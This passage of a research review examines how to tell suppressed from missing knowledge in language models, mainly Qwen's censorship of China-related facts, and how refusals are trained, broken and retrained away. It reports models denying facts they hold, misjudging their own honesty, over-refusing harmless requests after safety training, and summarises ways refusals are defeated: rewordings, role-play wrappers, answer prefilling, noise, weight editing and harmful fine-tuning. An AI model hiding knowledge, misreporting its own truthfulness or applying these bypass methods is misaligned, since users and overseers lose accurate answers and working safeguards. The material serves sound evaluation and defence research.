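The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because a model that declines hard questions can look more accurate when only the questions it answers are counted. Suppose a model scores 0.8 on six questions and 0.4 on four others, for an average of 0.64. If it starts refusing the four hard ones, its average rises to 0.8 although its knowledge hasn't changed. If it also loses knowledge and its score on every question falls by 0.1, the average on the remaining six is 0.7, which is still higher than the original 0.64.

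Zahraei and colleagues partly answer this objection. For the smaller OLMo-3-7B, they compared only the items that all four versions had answered, and the score still rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after preference training. Selection can't explain that rise, but the comparison leaves out the questions that the later versions refused.

For those questions, the researchers read the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers at the first token of each refusal. Across the models, these hidden choices scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers given freely. But the two scores come from different questions, and the refused ones may have been easier. Rough knowledge of the region might be enough to do well on some of them. In most models, the hidden choices matched the country named in the prompt only slightly better than they matched other countries.

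The difference in average scores also disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the hidden choices still resembled the spread of human answers more closely. When three people read 500 responses labeled as refusals, they found a substantive answer in 27% of them. These labeling errors don't seem to have caused the difference on the 29 questions, because leaving out the doubtful cases made it slightly larger.

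Activation steering provides better evidence of suppression. By changing the strength of a refusal direction, Zahraei and colleagues could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer its probabilities had already favoured. In another experiment, they took internal values from a prompt about a country the model would answer questions about and copied them into a prompt about a country it would not. This reversed the model's decision in 42 of 48 cases, though the cases covered only eight questions in one model.

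Suppression is consistent with the failures on 11 of the study's 29 sensitive questions. On nine others, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily but their answers were far from the survey results, so there is no sign that a better answer was being suppressed.

### Probabilities of true and false statements

With the weights available, a tester doesn't have to wait for the model to state a fact. The tester can write a true statement and several false ones and calculate how probable the model finds each of them. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, did this for 31 facts on subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and Hong Kong. Let c be the text before the statement, t_j the j-th token of the true statement, and d_ij the j-th token of false statement i. The log-probability margin is

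margin = Σ_j log P(t_j | c, t_<j) − max_i Σ_j log P(d_ij | c, d_i,<j)

Here t_<j means the statement's tokens before the j-th. The first sum is the log-probability of the whole true statement, and the second term is that of the most probable false one. A positive margin means that the model gives the true statement a higher probability than any of the false ones. For the statement that the government deployed military forces against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square, Qwen3-8B-Base had a margin of +17.96, which makes the true statement about 63 million times as probable as the most probable false one. For the statement that mainland China censors discussion of the massacre, the margin was −17.56.

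Sanchez grouped the facts into four levels, from neutral to provocative. The margin was positive for eight of the nine neutral facts but only one of the five provocative ones, and he concludes that the model suppresses its knowledge as the framing becomes sharper. But the levels are not rewordings of the same question. The two Tiananmen statements above come from opposite ends of the scale and state different facts, and a model's training data could easily have included much about the shootings and little about later censorship. The results therefore can't show that framing changed the model's answer. They also can't show that later fine-tuning suppressed anything, because the model is a base model.

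Chance could account for many of the low scores. The published Tiananmen examples each rank one true statement against three false ones, so random ranking would put the true statement first a quarter of the time. If the other items have the same design, the results at the three sharper levels were close to chance, with the true statement first for six of 22 facts (27%).

Length also affects the margin, because each additional token lowers a statement's total log-probability. If the log-probability averages −2 per token, a true statement of 15 tokens totals −30 and a false one of 12 tokens totals −24. The margin is −6, even though the tokens in both statements are equally predictable on average. Dividing each total by the number of tokens reduces this problem but does not correct for differences in style.

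Pairs of statements work better if they differ in only one detail, such as a name or a date, and have the same number of tokens. The tester should then calculate the margin for the same pair in the base and fine-tuned models. The difference between the two margins shows how far training shifted the model towards or away from the true statement, because most effects of wording cancel out. If the margin falls from +6 to +1, the fine-tuned model still gives the true statement a higher probability, whatever answers it gives in conversation.

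Sanchez also trained a small add-on network to correct the margins. It learned all 15 facts in its training set and raised the margin above zero for 11% to 39% of the 16 others, depending on the model and the design. The network could have learned to prefer criticism of the Chinese government rather than bringing out hidden knowledge, because the true statements in the published examples are critical of the government and the false ones favour it. The baseline is also unclear, because the untouched 8B model passed 45% of the 31 facts in one measurement but only 6.5% of random selections from the same facts in another, a gap far too large for the selection to explain.

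### The model's judgement of its own answers

A model may recognise a false statement it has just produced. Casademunt and colleagues asked the two Qwen3 models to judge their own responses in two ways. One request presented the response as another model's work. The other was a follow-up question in the same conversation, asking whether the last response had been inaccurate or biased. The table shows the share of responses that each method flagged as false, with GPT-4.1 mini for comparison. The last row is for a probe of the models' internal values.

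| Method | Qwen3-32B: false responses | Qwen3-32B: truthful responses | Qwen3-VL-8B: false responses | Qwen3-VL-8B: truthful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, response presented as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, follow-up question | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |
| Probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 3.2% |

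When the responses appeared to come from another model, Qwen3-32B judged them almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. It caught nearly all of its false responses but wrongly flagged 29% of the truthful ones (standard error 9 percentage points). It did worse than chance on the follow-up question, saying it had made errors more often after truthful responses than after false ones. Asking a model directly whether it told the truth can therefore mislead, even when the model can tell the difference.

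The test was easier than judging responses in ordinary use because the researchers left out responses with conflicting scores, such as a mostly accurate answer with one false claim. The models may also have relied on tone, since responses on these subjects that read like government statements are often false, and a model could use that pattern without knowing the facts. To check, a tester could include accurate responses written in official language and critical responses with a wrong name or date. A model that uses its knowledge should accept the first kind and flag the second.

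### Probes and changes to internal values

The linear probe in the table was trained on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to the censored subjects. In each pair, the model processed the same statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on false and truthful responses, was 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for the smaller model, compared with 50% for guessing.

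Casademunt and colleagues see this as further evidence that the models represent the truth internally, but it is weaker than the study's other evidence. The probe did much worse in their preliminary results. On the ten questions they had set aside for tuning, it had only about a 55% chance of ranking a false response above a truthful one, for both models. On a general set of true and false answers, it reached 61% for one model and 53% for the other. Because of how they trained it, the probe may partly detect that a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than that a statement is false.

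Changing a model's internal values can show that they affect its answer. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that removing a direction associated with politically sensitive subjects led to accurate answers in most of the models tested, but one model described the wrong historical events. The paper attributes this to knowledge and censorship being entangled in that model, so that removing one damaged the other. A wrong answer after such a change therefore doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact beforehand.

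The same work found that refusals in one model family fell to zero over three generations while slanted accounts became more common. A tester who looks for hidden knowledge only where a model refuses to answer would miss most of it in the newest of these models.

### Recovery after unrelated training

Further training can bring back facts that aren't in the training material, which is hard to explain unless the model already had them. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen3 models on conversations in which a user asks whether the assistant's previous response was honest and the assistant answers truthfully. Qwen3-32B generated these conversations, which were unrelated to the censored subjects. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking recovered 73.2% of the facts, up from 26.5%, a larger gain than with any other method. Qwen3-32B improved less, from 68.8% to 77.3%.

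Ordinary chat training on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, so further training of almost any kind might weaken the censorship. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers replaced Alpaca's answers with ones from DeepSeek. They suggest that the original answers may have moved the models towards non-Chinese values. Under either explanation, the models probably already had the knowledge, since a general set of chat answers is very unlikely to teach a model why China detained Liu Xiaobo.

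No method removed all the false statements. After honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted 20.2% of the facts across its ten responses, and 37% of its individual responses contained at least one contradiction. It may still be suppressing some of these facts and may lack knowledge of others. The study doesn't show how many fall into each group, because the reference facts came from a different model. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 97.8% of them, but an uncensored Qwen model of the same size might recover fewer.

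### When training implants a false fact

The evidence so far mostly supports suppression, but fine-tuning can also change what a model treats as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents as if a false fact were true, and the researchers train another model on them. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

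They implanted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to an incorrect law of gravity. The trained models used most of these facts when writing code or making estimates, though the requests didn't mention them. The models also held to most of them when told that their training had contained falsehoods, and during a four-turn debate with another model. Many methods for bringing out suppressed knowledge assume that the model has a better answer than the one it gives. These methods should work less well here, because the false fact has become the model's best answer.

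Readings of the model's internal activations mostly supported the same conclusion. A standard truth probe classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, except in the most absurd cases. In a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's pretraining data ended.

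Successfully implanting a false fact doesn't necessarily erase the true one. In one example, after Qwen3-32B had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, its written reasoning still included 350 °F as common advice but rejected it. A model trained on a false history of June 1989 might likewise recall the accurate account but attribute it to foreign critics.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, point out that behaviour alone cannot establish what a model believes. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. They wanted a single model that would accept any new fact placed there. On simple questions about facts absent from its training, the share of responses that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%.

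To examine more than the models' answers, the researchers converted the internal values of middle layers into the words those values favour, then counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". When the original model was given a false fact, these words appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no fact. When the trained model was given a false fact, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts.

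The model had never trained on these particular false facts, so its weights presumably still contained the true ones. An internal reading can therefore show no sign of disbelief even when another prompt could still bring out the true facts.

A second round of training rewarded the model for using a fact without naming the prompt as its source. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their tests harder to trust, because the tests measured, among other things, whether the model named the source. Similarly, if a developer trains a model until it passes a test for suppressed knowledge, the test provides much weaker evidence about what the model has retained.

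### Facts the model never had

Models sometimes deny real events because they happened after the models' knowledge cutoff. Slocum and colleagues found that the original Llama model often favoured false versions of such events. They had chosen newsworthy events, like the fall of Syria's Assad government, which were so surprising that it seemed more plausible they hadn't happened. The model was making a reasonable guess from old information and had no true account to suppress.

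A refusal can have the same cause. When Slocum and colleagues asked open questions about these recent events, the original model declined to answer half the time because the events fell after its cutoff. A tester who included such events in a list of political questions might count these refusals as censorship. The event's date and the base model's answers help distinguish censorship from missing knowledge. For obscure older events, the base model's answers are the more useful check, because an event can predate the cutoff and still be missing from the pretraining text.

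### Attempts to make a model forget

Even machine unlearning, which is training intended to remove chosen facts from a model while keeping the rest, often leaves those facts recoverable. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model that can't recall a fact directly can often work it out from related facts. For example, a model that no longer gives a person's birthplace might infer it from where her parents lived when she was born. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes recovering supposedly forgotten knowledge by changing only the prompt.

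Harmless further training can also reverse unlearning. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) uses training texts that overlap to varying degrees with the material the model was meant to forget. All of them brought back some of that material, and texts with more overlap brought back more. Recovery after training on a closely related text is weaker evidence that the model kept the knowledge, because the text may supply part of the answer.

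Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, argue that unlearning changes how a model's knowledge is organised as well as its output. They studied facts about Harry Potter and US senators in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, the models recalled a fact more often if it had more connections to the rest of their knowledge, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Unlearning reversed this pattern. Shah and colleagues take a further experiment on cause and effect as evidence that the knowledge was reorganised. This is compatible with the recovery results, since a fact that loses some connections can still be recoverable through others.

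### What would show real loss

Failing to recover a fact is only weak evidence that the model has lost it, so the result should be compared with that of a model that never had the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines the ideal comparison as a model retrained without the material in question. Fine-tuning that model on harmless data should not produce the fact, whereas unlearned models tend to recover it.

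Suppose a base model states 80% of a set of facts correctly, while a fine-tuned version and a control model trained without those facts each state only 5%. The fine-tuned and control models then receive the same further training, which is unrelated to the facts. If the fine-tuned model rises to 60% and the control stays at 5%, fine-tuning had mostly hidden the facts. If both stay at 5%, the further training may have been too weak to bring the facts back. If the same training does bring back other facts that a developer is known to have suppressed, the fine-tuned model has plausibly lost the original set.

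The tester can then train both models on the missing facts. As in Jain and colleagues' experiments with story plots, the speed of learning matters more than the final score. If the fine-tuned model needs as many examples as the control, it has no measurable head start. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with several common unlearning methods regained their facts rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of a model retrained without the material.

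The strongest case for real loss would therefore require several results together. The base model would produce the fact, but the fine-tuned model would not produce it in any tested language or format, or infer it from related facts. The fine-tuned model would also no longer assign a higher probability to the true statement than to a closely matched false one. It would recover the fact no better than the control after unrelated training, and relearn it no faster from direct examples. In Casademunt and colleagues' tests, Qwen did not meet this standard for most of the reference facts, because unrelated training brought them back.

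Few testers can afford to retrain a large model without one subject, though a developer who filters the subject out of the pretraining data ends up with a similar control. A cheaper experiment is to teach invented facts to one copy of a small base model but not to another, then give both copies the same refusal training and recovery tests. This shows whether the tests can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Testers can also ask the commercial model about events after its knowledge cutoff to see how often each method produces a correct answer by guessing.

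## Training refusals and positions that hold, and training them away

If a model answers a reworded request that it should refuse, its developer can train it further to refuse that request. Someone else can download the model and train the refusal out, or replace a position they object to. A refusal is robust to prompts if it survives changes to the text the model receives while the weights stay the same. It is robust to modification if it survives changes to the weights. Most remedies aim only at robustness to prompts.

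### More varied refusal examples

The most obvious remedy is to add training examples that refuse the wordings the model failed to refuse. This taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense, but it also greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. Training on reasons instead of stock refusal phrases reduced these false refusals but made models slightly less safe. To avoid both problems, a developer probably has to vary the requests and the refusals together, and add harmless requests in the same styles.

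The harmless requests matter because a model can learn to treat a style, like a single word, as a cue for refusal. If every training request set in a play is harmful, the model can learn to refuse anything set in a play. The same applies to each language, chat format or type of character the developer adds.

Training on too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) cites work by Bianchi and colleagues in which 300 to 500 carefully chosen safety examples improved refusals without making the model less useful, but larger sets caused these false refusals. The best number for a large commercial model may be quite different, so the developer should measure false refusals as the set grows.

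### Keeping some variants out of training

A retrained model will nearly always do better on the variants in its training data. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the developer has to leave some requests and some kinds of rewording out of that data. The table shows invented rates at which a model answers harmful requests.

| Requests | Kinds of rewording | Before retraining | After retraining |
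|---|---|---|---|
| In training | In training | 40% | 1% |
| New | In training | 40% | 3% |
| In training | New | 40% | 24% |
| New | New | 40% | 27% |

This model has learned to handle new requests but has made much less progress on new kinds of rewording. A test that included only familiar kinds would have shown near-complete success. The developer should hold out a whole kind of rewording, such as all role-play or all translations, rather than a few individual paraphrases, because two paraphrases in the same style are almost duplicates. The harmless controls should be split in the same way.

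Choosing test variants because the old model failed on them can make retraining look more effective than it was. Suppose a model answers each of 200 variants half the time and refuses otherwise, and a tester samples each one once. About 100 get an answer. If the tester keeps those 100 and samples the same model again, it will refuse about 50 of them, which looks like a large improvement even though the model hasn't changed. The tester should therefore draw new samples from both the old and the retrained model. Searching for new failures in the retrained model is also worthwhile, since training may have created weak points that the old model didn't have.

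A developer who tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores best on the reserved variants has used those variants to choose the model, so the final score should come from a different set.

### Returning to a refusal after a bad start

Qi and colleagues, who found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, proposed a way in 2024 to extend its effect to later tokens. An ordinary training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, but theirs insert the beginning of a harmful answer between the two, so that the model learns to stop and refuse. If x is the request and h is the harmful beginning, these examples raise p(refusal | x, h), whereas ordinary training raises p(refusal | x).

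After this training, the differences between the model's token probabilities and the base model's extended further into harmful answers. The model also better resisted attacks that supply the first words of the answer, add text optimised by a program to defeat refusals, or sample repeatedly at different settings.

The remedy could help with ordinary rewording too. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rewording lowers the chance of an immediate refusal from 98% to 60%. If the model never goes back to refusing once it starts to comply, it gives a harmful answer 40% of the time. Going back to refusing in four out of five of those cases would lower the rate to 8%. But the scorer has to read the whole response, because a model that stops late may already have given usable details.

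A model trained this way might also break off harmless answers that begin like harmful ones, such as an explanation of how a poison affects the body, so the controls should include such requests. Positions are harder to train this way because an accurate account of an event and a false one can share their first few sentences. The equivalent training examples would have to state something false and then correct it.

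Later methods such as *ShallowDefend* and *SAVeR²* also try to make refusals hold deeper into a response. That does not ensure that refusals hold when a request is reworded, so these methods need the same test on new kinds of rewording.

### Training for the same answer with and without a wrapper

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to ignore text that should make no difference. The model first answers a plain request. The researchers then put the request in a wrapper, such as a role-play frame, and train the model to give its earlier answer again. If x is the plain request, w(x) the wrapped one and y the model's own answer to x, training minimises

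L = −log p(y | w(x))

They also tested a version that trains the model's internal activations for the wrapped request to match those for the plain one. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, both versions were about equally good at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated beliefs. Training on answers worked better against wrappers designed to defeat refusals, cutting their success rate on one test set from about 68% to about 3%.

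The current model writes the answers, so the method needs no fixed collection of refusals. Such a collection becomes outdated when a developer changes its policy, and answers copied from an older model can make a newer one less capable.

Consistency training copies the model's answer to the plain prompt, whether or not that answer is correct. Some Qwen models deny the killings of June 1989 in a normal chat but describe them accurately when the chat template is removed. Training these models to match their normal chat answers would spread the denial to the other format, which would lower the flip rate but make the models less truthful. The developer therefore has to check the plain answers before training and leave out any wrapper that changes the right answer, such as a user's statement that they want to die.

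### Random noise inside the model

Shahani and Scheutz tested refusals without changing the prompt. They added random numbers, centred on zero, to a model's internal values at every layer while it processed harmful requests. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified the responses as safe or unsafe. The noise increased harmful responses in most of the models tested, by up to 27%.

They searched for noise levels at which the text was still readable and the score differed significantly from normal, so the statistical significance of the results is weaker evidence. The experiment also included no harmless requests, so it can't show how the noise affected refusals in general.

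Shahani and Scheutz conclude that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection. They use "deeper" to mean more training, whereas Qi and colleagues use it to mean training that affects later tokens. Shahani and Scheutz drew their conclusion from fine-tuning the base version of Gemma 2B on school mathematics problems, varying the number of different examples and of passes through the data. More training helped at first, but under strong noise all the versions ended up in the same range. This suggests that extra training on a skill doesn't protect it from strong noise, but the experiment didn't test whether extra refusal training protects refusals.

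Qwen2.5 was an exception. As the noise increased, it went straight from coherent refusals to unreadable text or no text. Shahani and Scheutz attribute this to the reinforcement learning in its training. They may be right, but Qwen2.5 differs from the other models in many other ways.

Testing a model's resistance to random noise is a poor substitute for testing it on reworded prompts. Noise shifts the model's internal values in no particular direction, whereas a change of tense or speaker shifts them in directions that carry meaning for the model, so a model could easily withstand noise and still fail on a reworded prompt.

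### When someone changes the weights

Editing a model's open weights can remove its refusals. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the UK non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported in October 2026 that every model edited this way failed its safety test, which covered more than 130 models. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3. Unedited open-weight models scored about as well as closed ones. A good score for a developer's original model therefore doesn't show how well its refusals will survive editing by other people.

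Further fine-tuning can quickly have a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Even harmless training material can weaken refusals, as it did in the experiments with chat templates.

Qi and colleagues also designed a training objective that limits how far later fine-tuning can change the first tokens, which made refusals last longer under harmful training. This helps a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, because the company chooses the objective, but someone who downloads the weights can use a different one.

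### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Removing a model's refusals won't bring out dangerous knowledge the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the pretraining data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They measured the result with questions on related biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

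The filtered models did much worse on those questions and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods could withstand. These figures aren't directly comparable to the six steps in Qi and colleagues' experiment, because that training only had to stop the model from refusing to use knowledge it already had.

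Filtering has limits even where it works. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A developer has to choose which subjects to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage, and can't apply the method to a finished model. Legitimate questions close to a filtered subject may also get worse answers. A filtered model may give a confident wrong answer instead of refusing, so a test has to check whether the answer would work, which a refusal rate can't show.

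The same technique could make political censorship much harder to undo. If a model were pretrained without any account of the June 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, neither a truthful prompt nor unrelated training could make it recall what happened.

### Retraining Qwen's answers about China

In November 2026, the American AI company Nous Research released Arete-27B, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B retrained to stop it from giving the Chinese government's account as its own. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* that Nous collected 34,878 prompts on seven topics and used Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, as the teacher to answer them. Nous kept 29,236 of the answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning, making two passes that totaled about 53 million tokens.

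Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts, each paired with two to four facts, taken from a source document, that a good answer should state. According to PyTorchKR's *Arete-27B* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, 564 of the prompts ask for documented facts, 222 test whether the model accepts an official interpretation of an event, and 17 rule out an evasive answer in advance.

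Grok 4.7 judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. It marked each fact as stated, missed or contradicted. A response that stated every fact scored 5, and one that stated none or contradicted any scored 0. Grok also recorded whether each response adopted the state's account and, if it did, had to quote the phrase that showed this. Each model answered every prompt five times. The table gives the averages for some of the models.

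| Model | Fact score (0–5) | Responses adopting the state's account |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (teacher) | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |

Retraining reduced the number of prompts on which Qwen adopted the state's account from about 177 to about seven, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The biggest improvement was on freedom of expression, where the rate of adopting the state's account fell from 60% to 1% and the fact score rose from 0.89 to 2.44. Nous ran Qwen and Arete at a temperature of zero and the other models at 0.6. At 0.6, Qwen and Arete scored 2.24 and 2.88 on facts, so the gain hardly depends on temperature.

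The two measures need to be read together, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, states more of the facts than Arete but adopts the state's account far more often. A model can also avoid the state's account by refusing to answer, but Arete's fact score rose, so it didn't improve simply by refusing more.

The judge's accuracy is less certain. Nous developed the judge's rules on 25 prompts that people had also graded, and revised the rules three times where the judge and the people disagreed. Those prompts shaped the rules, so they can't serve as an independent check. The judge flagged only 0.3% of the teacher's responses, which suggests few false alarms. But because the judge needs an exact quotation, it could miss a response that favours the government by leaving something out.

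### Hirundo's version of Qwen

Hirundo told CBS News that its "Westernized" version of Qwen showed censorship, propaganda or bias 2.8% of the time, compared with 89.8% in its test of the original. The company edits the weights directly and says this largely preserved the model's abilities in reasoning, coding and other tasks.

Hirundo's drop is larger than Nous's, but this doesn't show that its method works better. Hirundo used its own prompts and counted censorship and bias as well as propaganda, whereas Nous counted only responses that adopted the state's account. The starting rates, 89.8% and 22%, probably differ more because of these choices than because of any difference between the Qwen models.

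Both companies tested their own products. Nous published its weights, prompts, training data and grading scripts, so others can repeat its test or replace the judge. A fair comparison would run both retrained models and their originals on a third party's prompts.

### Was the bias shallow?

Nous concludes that the bias in Alibaba's model was shallow. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* quotes Nous as saying, "It is applied late, it is applied thin". In this account, training on fifty million tokens removed the bias and left the rest of the model unchanged.

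Fine-tuning can override habits from pretraining, such as a base model's tendency to follow a question with more questions, so the success of the retraining doesn't show that the bias arose after pretraining. Only a comparison with the base model could show when it arose.

It is also hard to judge how shallow the bias was. The run used 53 million tokens, far fewer than pretraining, but it took 1,202 steps and could change all the weights in the language part of the model. Measuring the model after 5, 50 and 500 steps would show how much of that training was needed.

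A more serious doubt is that the teacher's answers may have supplied facts that Qwen didn't have. Nous removed every training prompt that overlapped with the test, but the answers to the remaining prompts could still contain facts needed for the test. For example, a training answer about Liu Xiaobo's life could mention Charter 08, which would help Qwen answer a test prompt about why China detained him.

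The scores give Nous's view some support. According to Razzaq, the number of responses with a fact score of zero fell from 359 to 216. If these counts come from the same runs as the averages, the other responses averaged about 4.2 for Qwen before retraining and about 4.1 for Arete, so the entire gain came from having fewer zeros. If the training had mainly added knowledge, one might expect responses that already contained some of the facts to become more complete, but on average they did not.

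Retraining could remove some zeros without teaching the model anything new. A response that states three facts and contradicts a fourth scores 0, but the same response without the contradiction scores 4. The pattern therefore fits suppressed knowledge. But the zeros were probably most common on the censored subjects, which the teacher's answers also covered, so the model could have learned the facts from those answers.

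The amount of training data weakly supports the same conclusion. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to implant each false fact, while Nous used about 29,000 answers across all its subjects, so few facts can have appeared very often in the Nous data. But a model may need far fewer examples to learn a true fact that fits what it has already learned than a false one that conflicts with it.

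Nous's published data allow a better test. A researcher could search the teacher's answers for each required fact and compare the gains on facts that appear there with the gains on facts that don't. Similar gains would suggest that Qwen already contained the facts. A researcher could also train on six of the seven topics and test on the seventh, or run the original Qwen without its chat template, since that brought out many suppressed facts in older Qwen models. Training on unrelated material also restored facts in those models, so it would be surprising if Qwen3.8 had lost all of its information on these subjects.

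The model may lack some of the relevant knowledge. Arete still scored zero on 216 prompts but adopted the state's account on only about seven, so most of those zeros must have another cause, such as an evasive answer or a fact missing from the model.

The claim that the retraining changed nothing else rests on a few measurements of ability. Arete scored 65.60% on Hermes Bench, compared with 65.77% for the original, and 70% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 67%. These results are reassuring for coding and similar work, but they don't measure Arete's refusals of harmful requests, which training on helpful answers can weaken, or its positions on subjects other than China. Arete may also have picked up the teacher's leanings, and questions about contested actions of Western governments would help reveal them.

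Nous adds that anyone can change the values of an open model with one more round of fine-tuning. That must apply to Arete too, so its new answers may hold under many prompts and still disappear when someone fine-tunes it again.

### Testing Arete beyond English questions

All of Nous's training and test prompts were in English, and Nous has published no results for Chinese, as PyTorchKR points out. Weeber and colleagues found that political training in English carried over almost fully to other Western European languages. It may not carry over as fully to Chinese, which is less closely related to English and in which text on these subjects often differs in content.

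*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI that cover more of the conditions in which people use a model. Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China in several languages, and varied the information about the user and the instructions for how to respond. It also ran the models with and without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Some Chinese models readily criticised the Chinese government. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered a short question about human rights violations with "Yes" and a list of documented abuses.

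A retest could run Arete and the original Qwen under the same conditions. It should also add prompts without the chat template, and role-play in which the character's job doesn't require the official line. If Arete adopts the state's account about 1% of the time in English but about as often as the original Qwen in Chinese, the retraining has mainly changed how it answers English questions. If the rate stays low in both languages but rises in the agent harness, the training data probably need examples of longer tasks.
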